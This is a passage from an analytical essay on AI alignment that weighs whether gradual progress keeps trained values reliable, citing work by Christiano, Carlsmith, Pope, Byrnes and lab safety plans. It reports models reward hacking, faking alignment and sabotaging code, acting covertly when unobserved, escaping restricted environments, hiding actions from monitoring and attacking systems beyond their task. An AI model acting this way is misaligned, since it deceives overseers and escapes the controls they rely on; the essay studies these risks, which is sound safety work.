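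Attacks haven't risen in step with discoveries so far. Hackaday notes that only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities catalogued this year are on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. In September, CyberScoop quoted a researcher at Trend Micro who had not "yet" seen a matching spike in attacks. This could mean the repairs are working, most of the flaws were never much use to attackers, or attackers haven't caught up.

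So Christiano is right about at least part of this case, since thousands of small repairs have made some important software safer without anyone having to perform a pivotal act. He can also count each repair as free energy denied to a hostile AI. But the repairs protect only against attacks on software, and they don't stop anyone from building a dangerous model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. Glasswing gives defenders a head start on those companies but can't restrain them.

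### Where the pressure comes from

Of the three readings of "necessarily", the security route mainly supports the one based on competition. By definition, a system hasn't practised safely on real dangerous inputs, but this doesn't mean that anyone has to expose a system to them. As an engineering matter, much defensive work can happen on isolated copies, with people deciding what to do about the results.

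Developers go beyond this because someone else is moving quickly. In Yudkowsky's argument, a rival will have a world-destroying AI within two years, and in the hospital case, an intruder needs only minutes. Without the rival, the leading developer could keep its system weak for as long as it liked. Yudkowsky says that an agreement among the powerful developers would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. He considers that very unlikely. This is a judgement about politics, and Christiano thinks it requires more knowledge of how governments work than Yudkowsky has shown.

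The hospital can gain time more cheaply by dividing its network into segments, so that an intruder who gets into one can't easily reach the others. Microsoft recommends this to its customers anyway, and it would also limit what the hospital's own AI could do with access to a single segment. If an intrusion can't spread beyond the billing office, a person may have time to decide how to respond.

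## Whether gradual change keeps each step familiar

The hospital can give its AI one segment of the network at a time, starting with the billing office and adding another only after the AI has behaved well in the last. The same idea suggests a general reply to the argument. A transformed world may be very unlike today's training data, but the change doesn't have to happen all at once. Suppose the health agency retrains its cancer system every year on the previous year's work. By year ten the programme may be far beyond anything the first version could have run, but the new version only has to cope with what has changed since year nine. Step 2 would then be true of the change as a whole but not of any single stage.

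Christiano gives a version of this reply when he answers Yudkowsky that developers can keep training a system as its abilities grow. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he says that no foreseeable way of building AI requires developers to train a system while it is unintelligent and then rely on the result once it is brilliant. He also doubts that an AI could hide great abilities until it was ready to use them, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, which selects against systems that hold back. He concludes that before any AI can develop molecular nanotechnology, people will have seen one do something slightly less impressive.

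OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents a similar view as company policy. OpenAI used to expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, and it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, as practice for that moment. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and wants to make each system safe by learning from the one before, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI also expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, so its approach depends on each step being small enough for lessons from one system to apply to the next. It warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

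This view is convenient for a company with products to release. Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that its post subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. As his complaint suggests, the gradual reply leaves open who has to show that the next step is small enough.

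### How smooth progress has been

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, makes the reply an explicit assumption, called approximate continuity. It assumes that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as computing power, research effort and data increase. It doesn't assume that progress will be smooth over time. If research effort rose a hundredfold in a month, abilities could rise sharply that month without violating the assumption.

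Developers can tolerate some surprises, as long as no model goes from incapable to reliable at a task in a single jump, surprises are rare enough to handle with reasonable effort, and each is confined to a narrow ability. If these conditions hold, developers don't need methods that would work on an arbitrarily powerful AI. They can prepare for the abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale, and test their methods as they go.

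Some of the evidence for continuity comes from the history of technology. Shah and colleagues cite a search for sudden progress in past technologies. It found several cases where a technology suddenly advanced by more than it would have in a century at its earlier rate, but the researcher concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely. When thousands of people work on different parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks.

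Shah and colleagues also cite evidence from AI itself. In one study, researchers could predict scores on broad tests to within 20 percentage points after a tenfold increase in computing power. Researchers in another study predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the computing power that the model needed. Individual tasks are less predictable, but most sudden gains on them are no larger than 50 points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few cases where a model went from guessing to scoring over 90%.

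This is good evidence about averages, though 20 points is a wide margin. The danger also depends on whether an AI can complete a whole plan, and that can change faster than its ability at each part. Suppose that breaking out of a test environment takes ten stages and an AI has an independent chance p of completing each one. Its chance of getting out is p¹⁰, which is about 3% at p = 0.7 and about 60% at p = 0.95. A developer who measured each stage would have warning of an escape, but one who only counted complete escapes might see almost nothing until quite late.

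Smooth growth in ability is also weak evidence about values. A single new compound was enough to distinguish between the cancer system's two possible sets of values. Continuous training can only narrow the gap between the training data and the first dangerous input, and someone still has to cross that gap.

OpenAI found unfamiliar behaviour when it let a model work for longer, which might seem a modest change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that it trained for long-running tasks and gave to a limited group inside the company. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and started monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

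OpenAI rightly sees this as support for iterative deployment, because the company found the failures in limited use and could respond to them. But the step wasn't familiar in the sense the reply requires. The weaker claim that developers will be able to survive and correct the surprises in each step is easier to defend.

### How much changes between reviews

Correction takes time, so the amount of change between reviews matters. Let one unit be the amount an AI's situation changes in a year at today's pace. If the pace is r units a year and developers retest and retrain the AI every T years, its situation changes by r × T units between reviews.

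| Pace | Time between reviews | Change between reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit a year | 6 months | 0.5 units |
| 10 units a year | 6 months | 5 units |
| 10 units a year | 18 days | 0.5 units |

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think AI that can replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, roughly a tenfold increase in pace. Global research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total thinking done by AI grows over 500 times as fast as the total done by people. Once the AI total rivals the human one, combined research effort would therefore grow much faster.

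To show what faster technological progress would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century compressed into a decade. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Because people's thinking doesn't speed up with the technology, they also imagine technology advancing at its normal speed while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

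Reviews every 18 days would be hard to fit into existing institutions. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days in advance, which would take up most of each cycle. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who cite this rule, suggest it may be why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out.

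However, slow procedures can also slow the change itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, including drug development. If no treatment can reach patients without a trial, the cancer programme can't get far ahead of its own evidence. The agency could make this a rule by allowing half a unit of change per six-month review, or one unit a year, whatever the pace elsewhere. But it can apply the rule only to its own system. If drug companies, other hospitals and criminals use faster AI, their changes will still show up in the system's inputs.

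### Gradual progress that speeds up

Smooth progress so far may also be a poor guide to what happens once AI can do research on its own. Until then, hardware, investment and the number of human researchers limit progress, and all of these grow fairly slowly. An AI doing research could think faster than a person and might get far more out of existing hardware. Someone could therefore agree with Christiano about progress up to that point and still expect a jump soon after.

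A simple model shows how this could happen without skipping any level of ability. Let x be the ability of the best AI, and suppose that better AI speeds up its own improvement:

dx/dt = x²/k

Getting from ability a to ability b takes k × (1/a − 1/b) months, so a larger k means slower progress. Suppose k is 100 while people lead the research and falls to 10 when AI takes over, at x = 2.

| Growth in ability | People lead throughout | AI takes over at x = 2 |
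|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 50 months | 50 months |
| From 2 to 4 | 25 months | 2.5 months |
| From 4 to 8 | 12.5 months | 1.25 months |

Developers who reviewed their systems every six months would have had eight reviews during the first doubling. The next two doublings together take less than four months, so both could happen between one review and the next. AI-led research needn't appear suddenly. It could have been improving for years while still worse than research led by people, and taken over only when it became better.

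Shah and colleagues accept that AI able to do expert-level AI research might well cause a large jump in capabilities over calendar time. This is consistent with their assumption because they measure progress against inputs that include research effort, and automated research counts as effort. They expect AI to take on much of the safety work too, so that more reviewing gets done as progress speeds up. In the table, developers could keep the steps the same size by reviewing at every doubling, if AI made the reviews ten times faster. The plan is coherent, but it relies on AI reviewers whose values come from the same kind of training. Shah and colleagues also concede that a drastic acceleration in abilities relative to the inputs would count as a jump.

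Christiano rejects the idea of a crucial threshold for self-improvement. He expects AI to get better at improving itself gradually, by doing research much as people do, and thinks Yudkowsky relies on a poor analogy with primate evolution. But he also says most intellectuals wildly overestimate how long it will take to get from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisable world. He thinks this will more likely take years than decades, with a real chance of it taking months. His reply to Yudkowsky is about how developers train AI, and it is compatible with a very fast transformation. Reviews every six months would happen six times in a three-year transformation but only once in a six-month one.

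### Small errors over many steps

Even if every step is small, errors can add up. Suppose each new version of the cancer system learns its values from the previous version and preserves 99% of the decisions people would want it to reach. After 100 steps, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of those decisions would remain, even though no single step introduced an error large enough to notice.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each step's losses are independent of the earlier ones. If every version failed on the same 1% of difficult cases, 99% of the verdicts would still be right after 100 steps. The result also depends on each version inheriting its predecessor's mistakes. If developers trained every version from scratch on people's own judgements, each would get about 99% right. Actual practice may fall in between, since Anthropic already uses Claude to generate some of its training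 data.

The most important assumption is that nobody corrects anything. Here is what happens after 100 steps if reviewers do:

| Correction after each step | Intended verdicts that survive |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Reviewers repair 10% of all wrong verdicts, old and new | 92% |
| Reviewers repair half of all wrong verdicts, old and new | 99% |
| Reviewers repair 90% of new errors but can never find the rest | 90% |

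Even fairly poor reviewers do well as long as every error has some chance of being caught, because they get many tries at it. In the second and third cases, the share of correct verdicts settles near the level in the table. In the last case it keeps falling, reaching 37% after 1,000 steps. So it matters more that reviewers can eventually catch every kind of error than that they catch most errors at once. Whether people can judge unfamiliar work well enough to do this is a separate problem.

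If reviewers only check that each version agrees with the last one on 99% of cases, all 100 steps pass, even though the small changes can add up to a large one. To catch this, reviewers need to keep some of the original cases and test every version on them. But a fixed set of cases goes out of date. By the programme's tenth year, people may have good reasons to change their minds about some of the old verdicts, and a system that has learned those reasons will look as if it has drifted.

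Whether smaller steps help depends on how much is lost at each one. Suppose developers cover the same distance in 200 steps instead of 100. If each step loses 0.5% instead of 1%, the final share is still about 37%. If each loses 0.25%, the share rises to about 61%. But if every round of retraining loses 1% however little has changed, the share falls to about 13%. More steps also give reviewers more chances to correct errors, which helps if they use them.

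All these rates are invented, so they don't show how much drift to expect. Shah and colleagues reasonably limit the scope of their plan by leaving goal drift for future work, but their case for continuity therefore doesn't address how goal drift could make gradual progress fail.

Christiano gives a reason for optimism by comparing AI training to animal breeding. He thinks that if people actively bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, the results would quite likely hold up across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities. In terms of the table, he assumes that each generation can find the faults in the next. That seems plausible for ordinary faults, but less so for faults the overseers share.

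### The pace so far

The gradual reply is strongest if the world changes over decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that it will in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between inventing a new AI method, building products with it and getting people to use them. A sudden improvement in methods doesn't directly change the economy, because organisations still have to change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

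Safety slows progress further where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a board game program, learned in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed them to collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. Self-driving cars are about the best real example of gradual change keeping each step familiar.

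Medicine provides a less encouraging example. The software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a warning is useful only before that happens. Moving from the test data to the ward might have looked like a small step. Slow adoption doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, but it limits how many patients are affected before somebody notices.

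Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that people adopt AI as fast as headlines suggest. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now old, and AI has since spread much faster in programming and mathematics, where people don't need a regulator's approval to use a new tool and can often check its output easily. AI research is also largely software work, so the field most able to speed up all the others has some of the weakest barriers to adoption.

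Competition doesn't always favour the least careful company. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, did better in the self-driving market than its more aggressive rival Cruise, partly because Cruise lost its licence. But this depended on a regulator that could take a licence away, and they exclude military AI from their analysis.

### Pausing and pacing

AI developers have shown they can stop and correct a step, at least briefly. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company suspended training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape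 and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

Eleven days would fit inside the 18-day cycle, so very fast reviews are possible for at least some problems. But a software flaw is much easier to recognise than a slight change in values. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several other weaknesses in a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified the fixes.

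The same month, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers across the industry should improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, though he added that "Progress will still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two main reasons: AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

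Suppose the critical level is ten units of change away and developers would reach it in one year without slowing down. With six-month reviews, the system faces five units of change between reviews. An extra year reduces this to 2.5 units, and two extra years to about 1.7. That is a big improvement, but keeping each step to half a unit would take 20 reviews, or one about every 55 days even with the two extra years. Slowing down makes the most difference if reviews also become more frequent.

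Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies, which could shorten the reviews. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and governments to coordinate worldwide. A follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence encourages others to race. The second complaint is more serious for the gradual reply, because one company can pause for 11 days by itself but can't give the world an extra year or two unless its rivals also slow down.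 Amodei accepts that some of this coordination will need government support.

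## How trained values behave in unfamiliar situations

How often developers need to review a system depends on how well its values hold up at each step. Step 3 of the argument is that training fixes those values only for situations like the ones in training. In CoinRun, this went wrong for a small agent that had played only one game. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which might make their values more stable. Researchers have started to test this by changing the setting, the tools or the length of the task.

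### When the setting changes

*Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a clear failure. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. The researchers told a model about such tricks, then trained it on real coding exercises where the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also started doing things that nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code, including code for the study.

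Next, they gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled chats. Afterwards it behaved well on chat-like tests but was still misaligned on agentic tasks, where a model uses tools and works through many steps. It could still write code, so the misalignment wasn't a capability failure.

This supports step 3, because the safety training had little effect outside chats. But the coding exercises changed the model's behaviour in situations that had little to do with coding. Training can clearly affect values in situations far from its examples, though the effects may not be what developers wanted.

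One remedy that worked was more varied safety training, much as moving the coin in a few levels had helped in CoinRun. Another was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the bad behaviour no longer spread. One explanation is that cheating teaches a model to be a rule-breaker only when it goes against people's wishes. The researchers had supplied the tricks, so the study doesn't show how often bad behaviour spreads this way in ordinary training.

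These repairs may also be less complete than they look. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide such misalignment "behind contextual triggers". A repaired model might then pass its tests and still misbehave when a particular cue appears.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about a set of written rules before it acts. They then tried the models on 26 tests, covering more than 180 environments, that were very different from the training material. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% of the time afterwards. These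 figures don't show whether the models remained competent, but they are good evidence that values can carry over to unfamiliar situations.

The main caveat is that the models often realised they were being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions rarer, so they couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. As an invented example, a model might act covertly 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it recognised 94% of tests, it would act covertly in about 0.4% of them overall, but its rate in real use could be close to 5%. The real gap may be small. The researchers also found some remaining misbehaviour when they looked harder for it.

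Longer tasks can also cause problems, as OpenAI found with the model it had trained for long-running work. The Hugging Face attacks and the September breach that led OpenAI to pause training both took skill, so they look more like cases of a model behaving in unintended ways than of a model lacking ability. But they don't show that unfamiliar situations caused the behaviour, since training may have rewarded something similar.

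### Counting the good cases

Failures like these get a lot of attention, but people rarely report that an agent stayed within its task. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count evidence in only one direction. They treat Sydney, the Bing chatbot that became hostile to some users in 2023, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat the absence of more such cases as evidence that it's easy. He thinks people who learn from the bad cases should also learn from the good ones.

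Someone who records only the failures of trained values in unfamiliar situations will end up much too pessimistic. Suppose one theory predicts failure in 20% of these situations and another predicts 2%. One failure favours the pessimistic theory by ten to one. One success favours the optimistic theory by only about 1.2 to one (0.98 against 0.80), but twelve independent successes favour it by about eleven to one, which is enough to outweigh the failure.

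But the successes have to come from situations where the two theories make different predictions. A million polite answers to routine questions tell us almost nothing about how a model would act if it could delete the hospital's flaw reports, so the tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research are better evidence than a much larger number of ordinary chats.

In the cases of misbehaviour Carlsmith knows of, the models mostly seem to be trying to finish a task, be helpful or harmless, or play a recognisable character. Some may have come to value power or survival for its own sake. He hasn't seen a clear case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal, though he says this could change fast.

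Carlsmith suggests that models might be less strange than pessimists expect, because they learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing before developers start shaping their behaviour. An AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but learning the concept early makes training more likely to build the AI's motives around it. Still, he found some of the reasoning that Apollo Research and OpenAI recorded in their tests "fairly creepy", and he thinks current models' motives may well turn out to be quite alien.

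### What evolution can show

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, doubt that the good behaviour of today's AIs will last. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities start to generalize far beyond its training while its good behaviour doesn't. They argue that experience corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its bad values. If the cancer system is wrong about how a drug works, its experiments will fail, but if it cares more about reviewers' approval than about patients, no experiment will correct that.

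People who argue that abilities can generalize without alignment use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, which left humans with hunger, sexual desire and other drives that usually had this effect. Humans later landed on the moon, but they also invented contraception. On this account, their abilities generalized but their "alignment" with passing on genes did not.

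In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that both halves of the story depend on peculiarities of evolution. For most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes accumulate. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture could preserve this learning. Pope assumes that a human brain updates twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation. Even if culture passes on only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, he estimates that it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

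AI developers waste far less learning than that. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, so there is no hidden reserve for an AI to unlock. Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen through AI doing AI research or collecting its own training data.

His point about values is more relevant to step 3. A modern person's brain learned in the city, from a childhood that included ice cream and television. Ancient and modern humans are therefore more like two systems trained differently than like one system trained on the ancient savannah and then moved to a city.

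Pope is right about this, and it makes evolution a poor example of goal misgeneralization. The point is less reassuring for a system that keeps learning after deployment. If the cancer system learns from its own results for ten years, some of that learning will happen in a world its developers never saw. The developers would then face a problem like the one modern humans illustrate, where the same learning process produces different values because it receives different data.

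Pope thinks progress is riskier when an AI repeatedly refines its own training data, because this could create feedback loops that lead it away from human values. He still thinks the risk is manageable, because rewarding an action in one situation most directly makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. He is less worried about improvements such as better optimizers, which he considers nearly value-neutral. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and expects no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. Researchers could check this by applying an advance and measuring whether the technique still works. But most of the 88 pairs would not directly test the case that worries him, because most of the advances on his list concern how models are built or trained efficiently, not what they learn from.

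### Learning that never stops

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also works on neuroscience, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training but thinks a related worry is still valid. He says open-ended progress consists of generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on them. He thinks Pope concentrates on how people pass ideas on and neglects how they generate and select them.

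A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics. They wouldn't need new data or a computer to check their proofs, because they can judge for themselves whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes calls this ability discernment. It improves with practice, and it works in law, business and philosophy, which have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean.

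Byrnes thought that the public AI models of the time lacked the full combination, mainly because they had no good way to keep what they had worked out. The mathematical results of 2026 show part of that combination, since models generated new proofs and Lean selected the correct ones. But in Epoch AI's tests, a discovery made in one attempt didn't help the model in the next. The cancer system would come closer to what Byrnes describes because it keeps its own results.

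To show how this could affect values, he imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to leave many descendants, so she gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and other sensible drives. She tests them in Africa, finds that they behave as she hoped, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are drinking Coca-Cola, using birth control and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them.

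Pope's objection to the evolution story is weaker here because these are the same learning brains that Ev designed. Humans changed their own surroundings, causing a huge auto-induced distribution shift. According to Byrnes, sweets, video games and social media satisfy old drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment, so human culture drifts over time towards something like reward hacking, even though most people don't want to take cocaine.

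Other writers, including Katja Grace, think Ev should be fairly pleased. Humans haven't died out, most still want children, and their descendants might one day settle other planets. Byrnes replies that the answer depends on what Ev wanted. Suppose people replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule that doesn't get cancer. Ev would be content if she wanted descendants with any kind of genetic material, but this would be a disaster if she specifically wanted DNA. Both wishes would have led her to design the same humans. The cancer system's developers face a similar uncertainty about what their system values, because values that looked the same in training may give opposite answers later.

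A reader of Byrnes's review objected that AI developers give much more detailed instructions than Ev did. Language models learn from court cases, books of philosophy and millions of accounts of how people reacted to things, while Ev had only a few crude drives. The reader also expected abilities to grow gradually, so that developers could learn from each model. Byrnes answered that he meant a different kind of progress. Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, yet people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

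His answer exposes a weakness in the gradual reply. Developers naturally plan their reviews around new models and retraining, but an AI that can accumulate its own discoveries could enter very different situations without anyone releasing a new model. Developers would have to review what the system has learned and can now do, even if they haven't changed it.

### Opinions about things nobody can do

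Beren Millidge and Pope argue the opposite, that alignment generalizes farther than competence, because it's usually easier to know what you want than to know how to get it. Most people have no idea how to make a super-plague, but they know they don't want one. If an AI can learn preferences from people, it can therefore learn preferences about things that neither it nor anyone else can do yet.

This is a good argument as long as the AI can recognise what people would object to. For example, people who could never have invented the glucose compound would still object to it because it hides tumours without treating them. The argument is weaker for the questions about manipulation or redefined cancer cells, where people haven't formed a clear preference.

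Byrnes mostly questions whether the AI will keep caring about these preferences as its ideas and options change. An optimist could reply that people will stay involved in every discovery and give their opinions as new options appear, which Byrnes thinks is how people used AI when he wrote. But he doesn't expect AI to make researchers ten times as productive until it can run the whole process of generation, selection and accumulation itself, and by then people may have trouble keeping up.

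The AI might instead use its creativity only on the assigned problem, such as how a protein folds, without rethinking its own motives. Byrnes says this probably depends on how developers build the AI, and he considers it neither safe by default nor hopeless. Developers might also do better than Ev by making the intended goal explicit. Ev couldn't make humans care about genetic fitness itself because they had no concept of it, whereas an AI may already have the concepts its developers want it to care about. Byrnes leans towards pessimism here too, since nobody has seen what happens to such a goal after many rounds of discovery. He accepts that close supervision would make the situation quite different from Ev's, because she left humans alone for 100,000 years.

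### What competence requires

The claim that the world corrects beliefs has some mathematical support. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent that copes well with a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate model of what causes what in its environment.

One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions there, and in every other ward that differs in some known way, the doctor has to understand how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms, not just which symptoms usually occur together.

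Richens and Everitt measure how well an agent does by its regret, δ:

δ = expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the agent's policy

They consider interventions that change one part of the environment, such as curing a disease, and random mixtures of these interventions. If the agent's regret is at most δ under all of them, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the environment's probabilities. For each variable v with direct causes c, the reconstructed probability P′ satisfies:

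|P′(v given c) − P(v given c)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

The proof relies on finding the points where the agent switches from one decision to another. In a simplified example, treatment A is better than treatment B by a in one kind of ward and worse by b in the other. A doctor who knows only that the chance of being in the first kind is q should choose A when q·a > (1 − q)·b. If the doctor switches at q = 25%, then a must be three times b. An observer who knows the doctor's goal can find many such switching points and use them to work out what the doctor must know about the wards. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 small simulated environments to see how the accuracy of the reconstructed model depended on the agent's regret.

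The theorem doesn't provide anything similar for goals. It takes the utility function as given and excludes shifts that change it. Richens and Everitt also show that a causal model of an environment is enough to find good policies for any objective defined on that environment. So the same model would benefit both a cancer system that favours helping patients and one that favours results reviewers accept. Both would need it to include the fact that the glucose compound makes tumours vanish from the scans without killing them. The first system would use this fact to reject the compound, and the second to recommend it.

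This supports Yudkowsky and Soares on one point, since very different goals can lead competent systems to the same model of the world. But it doesn't show that intended goals tend to fail under distribution shift. If U represents what people want, an agent with low regret under every shift is by definition already doing what they want. The theorem describes what such an agent must know, not whether training will produce one.

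Richens and Everitt's work also gives some reason for optimism. Researchers, including Richens, have proposed causal definitions of harm, deception and manipulation, but critics have doubted that these are practical, because the causal models they require are hard to learn. Richens and Everitt reply that a sufficiently robust agent must already have such a model, and that people can extract it by studying the agent's decisions. If they are right, an AI that understood the world well enough to cure cancer would have much of the knowledge it needs to avoid deceiving patients, though it might not care whether it deceived them.

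The result applies only to an agent that copes with interventions on every variable in its environment, which no real system does. The proof also covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as diagnosing a disease. A cancer programme changes its environment all the time. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases but haven't proved it.

People can partly correct an AI's bad values by judging what it does and retraining it, but only where they see the behaviour and recognise what is wrong with it. By contrast, wherever the AI runs an experiment, the result can correct a false belief.

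### How exact the values have to be

Whether imperfect generalization leads to disaster depends on how much error is tolerable. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares set the standard too high because they have in mind an AI that pursues long-term goals as hard as it can. He accepts that this kind of AI would need values that are almost exactly right, since extreme optimization for slightly wrong values could produce a world people would find worthless. But he thinks developers should instead aim for AI that follows instructions and rejects options to seize power.

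Values of this second kind apply to actions more than to outcomes. An AI that objects to lying in this way will refuse to lie now, even if refusing means it will tell five lies later. Carlsmith expects such values to tolerate more error. He compares recognising a cat in an unusual photograph, which requires a reasonably good concept of a cat, with creating the most cat-like picture possible, which pushes that concept to an extreme where small flaws matter much more. Rejecting dangerous options seems to him more like recognising cats.

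An AI with strange motives could also fail harmlessly. It might follow its instructions on the dangerous inputs it meets, or behave oddly without trying to seize power. Carlsmith says the pessimists have mostly shown that generalization will be imperfect, and haven't done enough to show that the errors will be catastrophic. He would like to see an argument that slightly different rules for rejecting options like seizing power would probably lead to disaster.

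His comparison is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how many options the AI considers. Suppose the AI fails to recognise one harmful option in 1,000. If it meets ten harmful options by chance, the risk that it accepts at least one is about 1%. Now suppose an AI with the same error rate searches a million plans for the most effective one, and 10,000 of them are harmful. It will fail to recognise about ten of the harmful plans, and if breaking the rules makes a plan more effective, one of those ten may well be the plan it chooses.

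Carlsmith takes this problem seriously and calls it the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that can't use one harmful method may find a similar one that its values don't rule out. This matters most when an AI has very many ways to gain power, which is another reason to restrict its options. He also worries about how strong the AI's values are. In the earlier example of a system that cheats whenever p·g > c, a system with a low c will cheat once the reward is large enough. But if c were infinite, the system would refuse to do anything that had even a tiny chance of counting as cheating. Carlsmith thinks developers will have to find something in between.

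He also questions whether a system has to go far beyond its training before it becomes dangerous. Developers could make an AI more intelligent while it has no harmful options, then train and test it at that level before giving it more important work. They could also keep training it on a random sample of that work. Suppose reviewers check 1% of the cancer system's decisions, and the system can't tell which ones. The other 99% might give it real chances to do harm, but they come from the same distribution as the decisions that reviewers check and correct. Step 3 would be much weaker for those decisions, as long as reviewers could judge the ones in their sample.

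Carlsmith still calls it "extremely scary" to rely on very powerful AI whose motives nobody understands. He hopes that less powerful systems can help people find a better way to build AI before anyone has to try this. He also says that an AI that could destroy the world has to meet a radically higher standard of reliability than an image classifier.

### A world that nobody can test

Some of the tests that would settle how an AI behaves in unfamiliar situations aren't possible yet, even when they would be safe. Carlsmith points out that developers may want to know how an AI would behave if it became much more intelligent, or if someone had really cured cancer. They can't collect that data now because neither has happened. Other data, such as records of projects that take many months, is scarce.

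Developers can partly get around this with simulations. They could tell the cancer system that a cure exists and see how it deals with simulated hospitals, patients and regulators who believe it too. This might reveal some bad values, and it would be much better than no test. But the simulation would contain only the changes its designers thought of, while the argument is mostly about changes that nobody foresees.

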